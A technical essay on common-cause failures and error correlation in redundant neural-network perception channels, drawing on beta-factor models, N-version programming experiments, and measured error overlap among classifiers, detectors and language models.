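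Learned channels can share labels, a backbone, a compiler and weather, and a single miss could easily need two shared causes together. For example, the channels may miss a pedestrian because their backbone has weak features for dark clothing and the pedestrian is wearing it in fog. Adding a beta for each cause would then count the miss twice. To avoid this, an analyst can treat the combination as a single cause or assign each miss to one cause by a fixed rule.

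### How well the assumptions fit learned channels

The hardware models describe failures that arrive over time and stay hidden until a test or a demand reveals them. Suppose a relay fails at a constant rate of 1 in 100,000 hours and technicians test it every 2,000 hours. A failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the relay fails on about 1% of demands, and testing twice as often would halve that. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, give the average probability of failure on demand for a 1oo3 group tested at interval τ:

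$$PFD = \frac{(\lambda\tau)^3}{4} + C_{1oo3}\,\beta\,\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

Both terms shrink when technicians test more often. But a network with fixed weights does not wear out between tests, so testing it weekly instead of monthly leaves its miss rate unchanged. Retraining the network can change the rate, and so can a change in its inputs, such as a new season, city or kind of vehicle on the road.

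The first term of the formula also contains a less obvious kind of dependence. A single relay is unavailable for λτ/2 of the time, and cubing this would give (λτ)³/8, half the actual value. The relays fail independently, but all three are most likely to be unavailable late in the test interval, so their hidden failures overlap more than the averages suggest. Networks' failures can overlap in the same way on difficult inputs.

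The timing of joint failures also matters, because an inspection after the first failure could prevent the rest. Rausand describes a room of gas detectors in which humidity makes every detector more likely to fail, though perhaps at widely separated times. Two networks with the same labelling fault leave no time for an inspection, because both miss the same crouching child at the same moment.

However, a shared fault may not cause both networks to fail every time. Shorthill and colleagues describe a software failure as an operating condition that triggers a hidden defect, and note that redundant components under different conditions may not all fail. If two cameras view the child from different positions, only one image may trigger the fault.

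The models also assume that channels are interchangeable. Rausand divides this assumption into three parts: the channels have equal failure rates, every combination of the same number of failures is equally likely, and removing some channels does not affect the others. The third part usually holds for separate networks with fixed weights, and may hold better for them than for pumps that share a load. The first two are doubtful whenever a team has deliberately made its channels different.

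Some engineers do not estimate a beta for channels that run identical software. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, describe a nuclear industry proposal to assess a plant as if a software fault had disabled the entire safety system. They object that this can understate the real safety margin. But the assumption that all channels fail together is correct for errors of learning in exact copies of a network reading the same images.

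When two channels have different miss rates, beta depends on which channel's misses are used as the denominator. If A misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, B misses 300, and a shared cause makes both miss the same 50, beta is 0.5 for A and 0.17 for B. Reporting the joint miss rate, 50 in 10,000, avoids this ambiguity.

Beta also depends on which inputs the channels receive. Suppose two detectors each miss 40% of pedestrians in fog and 0.2% in clear weather, and their misses are independent within each kind of weather. In a region where 2% of encounters happen in fog, each detector misses about 1% of pedestrians and both miss about 0.32%, which corresponds to a beta of about 0.32. In a region where only 0.2% happen in fog, each misses about 0.28%, both miss about 0.032%, and beta is about 0.11. If an analyst measured each detector's miss rate in the foggier region but used the beta from the clearer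 one, the model would predict about 0.12% joint misses, little more than a third of the true figure.

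## Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

Two detectors that share no fault can still fail together far more often than if their failures were independent, as in the fog example, because some inputs are hard for both. Software researchers developed a general theory of this effect in the 1980s. It suits learned channels better than models of hardware wear do, because it describes faults that exist from the start and show only on certain inputs.

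*The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes N-version programming as giving several teams the same requirements, letting each build its own program, running the programs in parallel and voting on their results. Some projects leave the differences between programs to chance, while others force them, for example by prescribing different algorithms. Supporters hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would write programs that failed independently.

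### How difficulty links separate versions

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why keeping the teams apart is not enough to stop their versions from failing on the same inputs. It treated each finished version as a random draw from all the programs that a development process could produce. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a version drawn this way fails on demand x. If 30 of every 100 teams would write a program that fails on x, then θ(x) = 0.3.

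1. On a randomly chosen demand X, one version fails with probability E[θ(X)], the average difficulty.
2. On one particular demand x, two separately developed versions both fail with probability θ(x)², because nothing connects the two teams.
3. Averaging the second step over all demands gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = E[\theta(X)]^2 + Var(\theta(X)).$$

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one demand to another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand that occurs in use is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Even for reliable versions, which rarely fail, the variance is positive if some demands are more likely to cause failures than others.

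Dividing by E[θ(X)] gives the conditional failure probability:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = E[\theta(X)] + \frac{Var(\theta(X))}{E[\theta(X)]}.$$

The first failure does not cause the second, but it is evidence that the demand is a hard one.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small invented example with five possible demands.

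| Demand | How often it occurs | Difficulty θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

One version fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0034% of demands, but they do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. When one version fails, the other also fails 64% of the time. A beta factor fitted to these figures would also be about 0.64, even though the two teams shared only the task. A beta estimated from joint failures can therefore be high even when there is no coupling factor to remove.

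The effect also occurs with less extreme difficulties. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population in which a version fails on 2 demands in 10,000 on average, and no demand causes more than a tenth of all versions to fail. A majority vote needed 17 of these versions to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, whereas the independence assumption predicts that five would be enough.

On a demand where more than half of all versions fail, adding versions makes a majority vote more likely to fail. If θ(x) = 0.6, a single version fails with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three with probability 0.65, and a majority vote of five with probability 0.68. A rule that lets any channel trigger the action avoids this problem because it fails only when every version fails, which for three versions has probability 0.6³, or 0.22.

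### Training runs as versions

For a learned channel, a version is the network produced by one training run. The random draw covers the seed (a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data), the data sample and the architecture. θ(x) is the share of possible training runs whose network misses the pedestrian in encounter x. Because x is the whole encounter rather than a single image, the two channels may observe it through different sensors.

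Littlewood and colleagues saw little chance of estimating θ(x) for ordinary software, since that would take many separately written programs. Estimating it is easier for networks, because a team that can train 20 of them can run all 20 on the same encounters and count how many miss each pedestrian.

The number of training runs that fail on an input reflects only what the team varied between runs. If all 20 runs use the same faulty labels, all 20 networks may miss a crouching child, and the team will estimate a difficulty θ(x) of 1 for an encounter that a network trained on better labels would have handled. When θ(x) is either 0 or 1 for every input, adding a second version does not reduce the failure rate, because both versions fail together exactly as often as one fails.

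The theory can also separate a shared cause from plain difficulty. Suppose that two channels use the same data D but otherwise come from separate runs. Let θ_D(x) be the difficulty for networks trained on D, and θ(x) its average over all the datasets that the team might have ended up with. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)]^2 + Var(\theta(X)) + E\bigl[Var_D(\theta_D(X))\bigr].$$

The last term is the increase in the probability of joint failure caused by sharing the data. Suppose half of all labelling vendors would leave crouching people without a box, and a network misses a crouching child exactly when its labels had this fault. Two networks both miss the child with probability 1/4 if they use separate vendors and 1/2 if they share one. Separate labelling can remove this increase, but not the joint failures that occur because the demand is hard for everyone.

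### When deliberate differences help

If chance differences leave versions dependent, a project can try to make the versions differ on purpose. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to this case in 1989. They gave each development method its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. One version from each method both fail on demand x with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging over demands gives

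$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + Cov(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)).$$

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the demands that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. If both versions are built with the same method, the two difficulty functions are identical and the covariance equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

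Suppose half of all encounters involve distant pedestrians and half involve pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars. Networks built by method A miss 1.8% of the distant pedestrians and 0.2% of the hidden ones, and networks built by method B do the reverse, so each network misses 1% overall. The covariance between the two methods' miss rates is negative, and this example is about as favourable as deliberate diversity gets.

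It turns positive if most encounters are easy. For example, if neither method has trouble with 90% of encounters, raising the miss rates on the remaining 10% to 18% and 2% keeps each network's overall miss rate at 1%.

| Joint misses per 10,000 encounters | Same method twice | One network from each method | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No easy encounters | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 90% easy encounters | 16 | 3.6 | 1 |

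The two methods still have opposite weaknesses, and combining them still removes more than three-quarters of the joint misses. But both now fail only within the same tenth of encounters, which outweighs their differences. Most driving is probably easy for any competent detector, so a negative covariance over all encounters would be surprising even for a well-chosen pair.

Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one dataset, which came from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They extend the warning to channels that use different sensors and physical principles, because these differences protect against sensor failures but do not ensure that the designers of the processing will find different cases hard.

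Diversity can also make a system less reliable. If method B is much less reliable than method A, a version from each may fail together more often than two versions from A. Under 2oo3 voting, a mixture of methods can do worse than three versions from one method, even when all the methods are equally reliable on average. A team choosing between a second network with the best architecture and a weaker network with a different architecture therefore has to compare how often each would miss the same inputs as the first network.

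### Averages and the pair at hand

All these formulas describe averages over the versions that a process might have produced. A team has one particular pair, and each of its two networks either fails on a given demand or does not, at least if it behaves deterministically. With ω_A(x) equal to 1 where network A fails and 0 elsewhere, and ω_B(x) defined likewise, the pair's joint failure probability is

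$$P(\text{A and B fail}) = P_A P_B + Cov(\omega_A(X), \omega_B(X)).$$

This covariance can differ widely from the population's. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular versions may have no failures in common, and that this would not refute the general result, just as two heads in two tosses would not prove a coin biased. The theory gives a team reason not to assume independence and can help it judge which way of building the channels is likelier to work, but the team has to test the finished pair to measure how strongly the two channels' failures depend on each other.

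### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities separately wrote the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out common faults. The programs then ran on one million random inputs, and a program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

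The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 tests, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. The common faults found in a preliminary analysis all involved programs from both participating universities, so they cannot be explained by the programmers having studied together.

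The published counts also allow a rough estimate of Eckhardt and Lee's quantities. An average program failed on 702 tests. An average pair failed together on 13, whereas independent failures would have overlapped on about 0.5, so the variance term accounts for almost all of the joint failures. When one program failed on a test, the chance that another also failed on it was about 1.8%, compared with 0.07% overall.

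Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Similar faults did not always produce joint failures, so comparing faults is a poor substitute for comparing failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but wrong at limited precision. This fault made two or more of them fail together on only eight tests. By contrast, overlooking one of the ways three points can lie on a line caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests.

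Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and several former students objected that the experiment's programs were small classroom exercises, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own six-language experiment, which had found few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They wrote that the six-language study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent, and had prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. They also noted that one participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience had made faults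 whose failures correlated with those of a student with no such experience.

The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group tested 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and again rejected the hypothesis that the versions fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes the work. Scale remains a fair objection, since Knight and Leveson tested programs of at most about a thousand lines and did not claim that their result would hold for other applications.

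### Whether dependent versions are still worth having

Les Hatton accepted that versions fail dependently but argued that several are still usually better than one, if the developer can afford them. Knight and Leveson's data support this on average. Three-program majority votes failed on about 37 tests in a million, and single programs failed 19 times as often. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed on only about one test in a million. Littlewood and colleagues note that, despite the average improvement, some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

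The advantage of voting over a single version may shrink as the versions improve. Hatton's argument assumes that it grows, though more slowly than it would if the versions failed independently. Suppose further testing had removed every failure in the experiment that occurred in only one program. The average program would then have failed on 139 tests instead of 702, but the average pair would still have failed together on 13. The advantage of a pair over a single program would have dropped from about 54-fold to 11-fold.

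Real debugging is less selective, but Knight and Leveson suspected that common faults are harder to find by testing, since whoever writes the tests may share the programmers' misconceptions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses the same trade-off, in which debugging makes versions more reliable but may make them less diverse. Two teams that improve their networks on the same hard cases could likewise make them more reliable but less diverse.

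Diversity can also be worthwhile because it protects against an unusually bad version. In a hypothetical case from Littlewood and colleagues, adding a second version only halves the average failure probability, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But the failure probability that developers can achieve with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, because the extra faults of the worst versions rarely coincide.

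Aircraft makers have judged this trade-off differently. Airbus used diverse software in the A320. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that protects against mistakes in the requirements. Teams that label data separately face a similar drawback, since they cannot correct each other's misunderstandings.

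### Programs written by AI

Coding agents, which are language models that write and test software, have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. The programs are ordinary code rather than learned channels, but trained models write them, so the programs' shared failures give some idea of whether separately trained models make the same mistakes.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with the original specification. They combined each of 23 models, running in five agent systems, with three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. They then ran all 48 programs on the same million random inputs. The table compares the results with those of 1986. The figures for pairs and for the students' three-program votes were calculated from the published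 counts.

| Per million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | About 126 | 115 |
| Failures of an average program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures of an average pair | 13 | 57 |
| Failures of an average three-program vote | 37 | 131 |

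The published figures imply that 18 of the agents' programs failed on the same 419 tests. Voting therefore reduced the agents' failures only threefold, compared with 19-fold for the students' programs. The number of tests with joint failures does not reflect this difference, because it counts a test once whether two programs fail on it or 18. By that measure, the agents' programs appear closer to independence, with 3.7 times as many joint failures as expected if failures were independent, compared with ten times for the students' programs.

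The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The main shared mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A set of 200 random tests has only about an 8% chance of including one of the 419 inputs, so the acceptance screening usually failed to detect the fault.

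Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful. They emphasise that 68% of all three-program combinations never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. However, the programs in their pool are not independent, because the pool can include the same model's programs in three languages. Changing the agent did not reliably prevent identical failures. Of the 121 pairs of programs that failed identically, 87 came from different agent systems.

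Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more tasks, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest. To judge a vote, they defined its redundancy effectiveness:

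$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{reliability of the vote} - \text{average reliability of its members}}{\text{reliability expected under independence} - \text{average reliability of its members}}.$$

Suppose the members solve 80% of problems on average, and their vote would solve 90% if they failed independently. If the vote actually solves 84%, it gains 4 of the expected 10 percentage points, so its effectiveness is 0.4. A value of 1 means that the vote gained the full improvement expected under independence.

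| Versions in the vote | Effectiveness, all combinations | All from one model | From different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Mixing models raised effectiveness far more than mixing programming languages or prompts. Mixing languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts hardly changed it. The best pair of models reached 0.69 with five versions, but one pair of weak models had negative effectiveness, meaning that voting made results worse. For learned channels, this suggests that changing the model may help more than repeating a training run with a new seed, though contest programs are only indirect evidence for pedestrian detection.

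The effectiveness figures do not isolate shared causes, because the independence baseline treats all tests of a problem as equally hard. The variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described therefore also counts as lost effectiveness. In a separate analysis of failure overlap, Nogueira and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting ordinary tests from edge cases. About 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected on the ordinary tests, and 72% did on the edge cases. The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs contained the same reasoning error.

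No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of the problems by itself. The strongest mixed pair reached 97%. The study left out the largest models of its time, but in any majority vote, weaker models can outvote a stronger one when they fail together. A 1oo2 rule avoids this problem because a weak second detector cannot cancel a correct detection.

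## How strongly the errors of neural networks are correlated

Researchers who test trained networks for dependence often report an error correlation, the Pearson correlation between "channel A fails" and "channel B fails" over a set of demands. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If two channels each fail with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

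$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

When the failure probability p is small, the error correlation ρ plays almost the same role as the beta factor. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 0.5% of pedestrians are missed by both, which is about 50 times as many as if the errors were independent.

Most measurements of error correlation come from image classification or language models, which are only analogies for a safety function. The measurements closest to a safety function come from camera and lidar detectors tested on a public driving dataset.

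### Early studies of image classifiers

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared sixteen standard convolutional networks with one another and with people. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The test images included ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes and pictures of one object with the texture of another.

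Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images even if their errors are independent. The study's measure, error consistency, removes this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}},$$

where c_obs is the observed share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If the two classifiers have the same error rate, κ equals the error correlation. Otherwise it is somewhat closer to zero.

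The highest value, 0.793, was between two networks of different families, with 121 and 18 layers, on line drawings. On the pictures with mismatched textures, the value was 0.711 between the widely used network ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. Between one person and another, it was 0.331. On such pictures, a person would have been a far more independent second channel than another network trained on ImageNet.

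Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, collected 82 models and compared a ResNet-50 with models that differed from it in random starting weights, training settings, architecture, training objective or dataset. For the main comparisons they used only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. They measured the share of images that exactly one model of a pair classified correctly. This share grew in the order listed above and was largest for models trained on different datasets.

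Combining a ResNet-50 (76.5% accurate) with ALIGN (75.5%), which was trained on a different and much larger dataset, gave 83.4% accuracy. A combination is rarely right when both members are wrong, so the two models probably failed together on at most about 17% of images. If their errors had been independent, they would have failed together on about 6%. The gain cannot be attributed to the data alone, because the most dissimilar models tended to differ in training objective as well.

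### Separate data and decorrelated training

Gottschalk and colleagues had automated driving in mind, but they tested small networks on toy image datasets. In each experiment they trained two networks on either the same data or disjoint data, with the same or different architectures and the same or different weight initialisation schemes. The networks classified handwritten letters (EMNIST) or small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR10). The last column of the table is calculated from the published correlations and accuracies, on the assumption that both networks in a pair are equally accurate.

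| Task and training data | Error correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, shared data | 0.71 | 91% | 6.5% |
| Letters, disjoint data | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 6.4% |
| Photographs, shared data | 0.73–0.74 | 72% | 22.5% |
| Photographs, disjoint data | 0.65–0.66 | 66% | 26% |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights moved the correlation by no more than about 0.01. But the second architecture only added one layer to a two-layer network, so this was a weak test of architectural diversity.

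Training the networks in a pair on disjoint data clearly lowered the correlation between their errors, but it did not make the pairs safer. Joint errors stayed almost the same on letters and rose on photographs, because the individual networks became less accurate. It is unclear why they became less accurate, since according to the paper every network trained on half of the data, including those in pairs that shared their data.

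Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation was close to 1 among the images on which the networks were most confident, and between 0.23 and 0.45 among the most uncertain. A system that discards uncertain outputs would therefore keep the confident errors, which almost always coincide.

One experiment added a training penalty whenever one network favoured the wrong answer that another had given, to reduce the correlation between their errors. With two networks, a moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of their combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. An extreme penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

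To imitate different sensors, the researchers used three-dimensional models of handwritten digits and showed them to each of five networks from a different angle. The table compares those networks with five others that all read the same images of letters.

| Five networks | Mean correlation | Average accuracy | At least one right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image, trained separately | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
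| Same image, penalty weight 10 | 0.53 | 88% | 97% | 90% |
| Same image, penalty weight 100 | 0.43 | 63% | 93% | 64% |
| Different views, trained separately | 0.24 | 75% | 97% | 82% |
| Different views, penalty weight 100 | 0.15 | 35% | 88% | 22% |

Giving the networks different views produced a much lower correlation between their errors than any penalty that left the networks usable. Five rather poor networks with different views were as likely to produce at least one correct answer as five good networks with the same image, though this comparison is loose because the tasks differ. The five networks with different views were still all wrong on about 3% of digits, about 30 times the rate expected from independent networks with the same accuracies. Adding the penalty to networks that already had different views only did harm.

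A strong penalty does not suit any voting rule. A mild penalty, with a weight of 10, slightly helps a system that needs one correct channel but hurts a system that needs three. Gottschalk and colleagues add that two channels can count as nearly independent only if their correlation is about as small as their failure probability, and showing this takes a great deal of test data.

### Ten architectures on one scene

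The largest recent test of architecture in image classification comes from agriculture. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify land cover in an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths per pixel. The models ranged from a linear classifier and a random forest to convolutional networks and a transformer. The researchers trained all ten on the same labelled scene and kept the test pixels away from the training pixels so that the models could not infer the answers from neighbouring pixels.

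Of the pixels that at least one model misclassified, 30% were misclassified by seven or more. The average overlap between two models' errors was 0.471. If overlap means the number of shared errors divided by the number of pixels that either model got wrong, two equally accurate models with this overlap would share about 64% of their errors. The four most accurate models, each from a different family, had a higher overlap of 0.537.

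In one training run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels, and every model misclassified 1,156 of these in all five runs. In 83% of the wrong answers on the 1,779 pixels, the model mistook one particular class for another. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the two classes look too alike in the recorded wavelengths. If so, adding an eleventh architecture would probably not help, but a sensor that measured something else might. The result comes from a single scene, so it provides little evidence about how correlated errors would be on roads.

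### Camera and lidar detectors in traffic

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a public dataset of real traffic, and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. They aimed to improve sensor fusion and did not report error correlations, but these can be calculated from the published shares of objects found by both, one or neither detector.

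| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Error correlation | Overlap of misses | Joint misses relative to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.5 times |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 1.9 times |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.8 times |
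| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.2 times |

In these results on safety perception, using a different sensor did not make a detector's misses independent. Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed a third of the objects that the lidar detector missed, compared with 18.7% of all objects at that range. The camera detector still found the other two-thirds of the objects that the lidar detector missed.

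The choice of metric also affects how the same pair of detectors compares across object types. Their errors are more correlated on cars than on pedestrians, but overlap slightly more on pedestrians. For a vehicle that brakes when either detector reports something, the joint miss rate matters most, and it is much higher for pedestrians. As distance increases, the correlation triples, while the ratio of the joint miss rate to the rate expected under independence falls from 1.8 to 1.2. Beyond 50 metres, both detectors miss most objects, so even independent detectors would often miss the same ones.

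The miss rates in the table do not carry over directly to a working car. Cao and colleagues counted an object as found only if the detected box overlapped the true one sufficiently when seen from above. A pedestrian's box 0.7 metres wide would fail this test if misplaced by about 0.4 metres, so the matching rule may account for some joint misses. The counts are also per frame instead of per encounter. Both detectors presumably learned from nuScenes' own training labels, so the study cannot separate the effect of shared labels from that of objects that are hard for any sensor to detect.

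### Why the metrics disagree

Doran published results for two pairs of small networks that read 10,000 handwritten digits. One pair consists of two fully connected networks that differ only in numerical precision. The other combines a fully connected network with a convolutional one. The task is only an analogy, but the results separate errors in which both networks gave the same wrong digit from errors in which they gave different wrong digits, so several metrics can be calculated for the same pair.

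| | Two fully connected networks | Fully connected and convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of each network | 160 and 151 | 160 and 42 |
| Both wrong | 126 | 25 |
| Both wrong with the same digit | 112 | 19 |
| Error correlation | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Overlap of errors | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Agreement when both err | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Share of the better network's errors that both make | 0.83 | 0.60 |

In the mixed pair, the fully connected network also fails on 60% of the digits that the convolutional network gets wrong, so adding it as a second channel would remove fewer than half of the failures. This is easy to miss because the pair's overlap is only 0.14, which makes the two networks look nearly independent.

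The overlap is low mainly because the networks have such different error rates. The weaker network makes 160 errors and the stronger one 42, so the overlap would be only 0.26 even if the weaker network repeated every error of the stronger one. The same imbalance limits the error correlation to at most 0.51. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the correlation by the highest value that the two error rates allow. For the mixed pair, this gives 0.59.

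A difference in error rates can severely limit how high the correlation between two channels' errors can be. If one channel misses 10% of pedestrians and the other misses 1%, all of them also missed by the first, the correlation is only 0.30. When either channel can trigger braking, the weaker one adds nothing, but someone who saw only the correlation might think it fairly independent.

Overlap also depends on accuracy when the channels have equal error rates. Independent channels have an overlap of 0.005 if each fails on 1% of inputs, and 0.33 if each fails on half. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without the error rates.

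Agreement when both err is the share of joint errors in which two models give the same wrong answer. It does not depend on how often joint errors occur. For a detector that either reports a pedestrian or does not, it is always 100%, because each input has only one possible wrong answer. It is useful when a system compares classes or numbers, since two different wrong answers would reveal a failure. In the mixed pair, 6 of the 25 joint errors would have shown up as disagreements.

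Wrong test labels distort all three metrics. Suppose two classifiers each truly err on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, and 0.5% of the test labels are wrong. Both classifiers usually give the true answer on the mislabeled inputs and are therefore scored as wrong. The measured correlation is then about 0.33 instead of 0, the overlap is 0.20 instead of 0.005, and the agreement when both err is about 98%.

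The same labels would inflate the measured correlation less for weaker classifiers. If each were truly wrong on 5% of inputs, the measured correlation would be only about 0.08. Improving two classifiers can therefore appear to make their errors more correlated when only the share of false errors has grown. Some of the confident joint errors in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments may be false in this way. The opposite distortion occurs when the test labels repeat a mistake in the training labels, as with the crouching child.

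### What language models add

Language models offer far larger samples than perception systems, but only as an analogy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time.

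Models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2 points more often on the second. Accuracy was more strongly associated with agreement on the second leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average models. The corresponding increase on the first leaderboard was 5 points, less than the 8 points associated with a shared base architecture.

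A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published relationship between the two models. In a safety analysis, such a figure would justify asking both suppliers where their models came from, though it does not prove a common origin.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their metric treats different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. It also adjusts for accuracy, so the trend can't be explained simply by accurate models agreeing because they are usually right. Errors in the answer keys could still produce part of the trend, for the reason just described.

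Gorbett and colleagues give some evidence that label noise does not fully explain the correlation between models' errors. They asked 15 models from five families to judge whether statements were true, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer from the models' internal activity. The correlation between the probes' errors was 0.36 on a curated dataset with almost no wrong labels and 0.19 on the noisiest dataset.

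*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested models from five developers on 500 everyday calculations and found error correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65. The models' accuracies ranged from 45% to 63%, and two models at those extremes could not have an error correlation above 0.69. The upper end of the reported range may therefore be close to complete dependence.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three developers' models on 568 questions about future events. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would therefore have a correlation of 1, whatever their reasoning, because the outcomes are the same for both. Some of the 0.77 reflects how unpredictable the events were, which makes it unsuitable as a correlation between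 failures.

### Lower correlation with almost as many joint errors

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. Using two kinds of probe, they counted how often two models both accepted a false statement.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference probe, error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mean-difference probe, both accept a false statement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
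| Logistic probe, error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic probe, both accept a false statement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation in both cases, but joint errors fell slightly with one probe and rose slightly with the other. This was partly because two of the families contained only one model each, and these models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing still reduced joint errors by only about one percentage point with the first probe and made no difference with the second.

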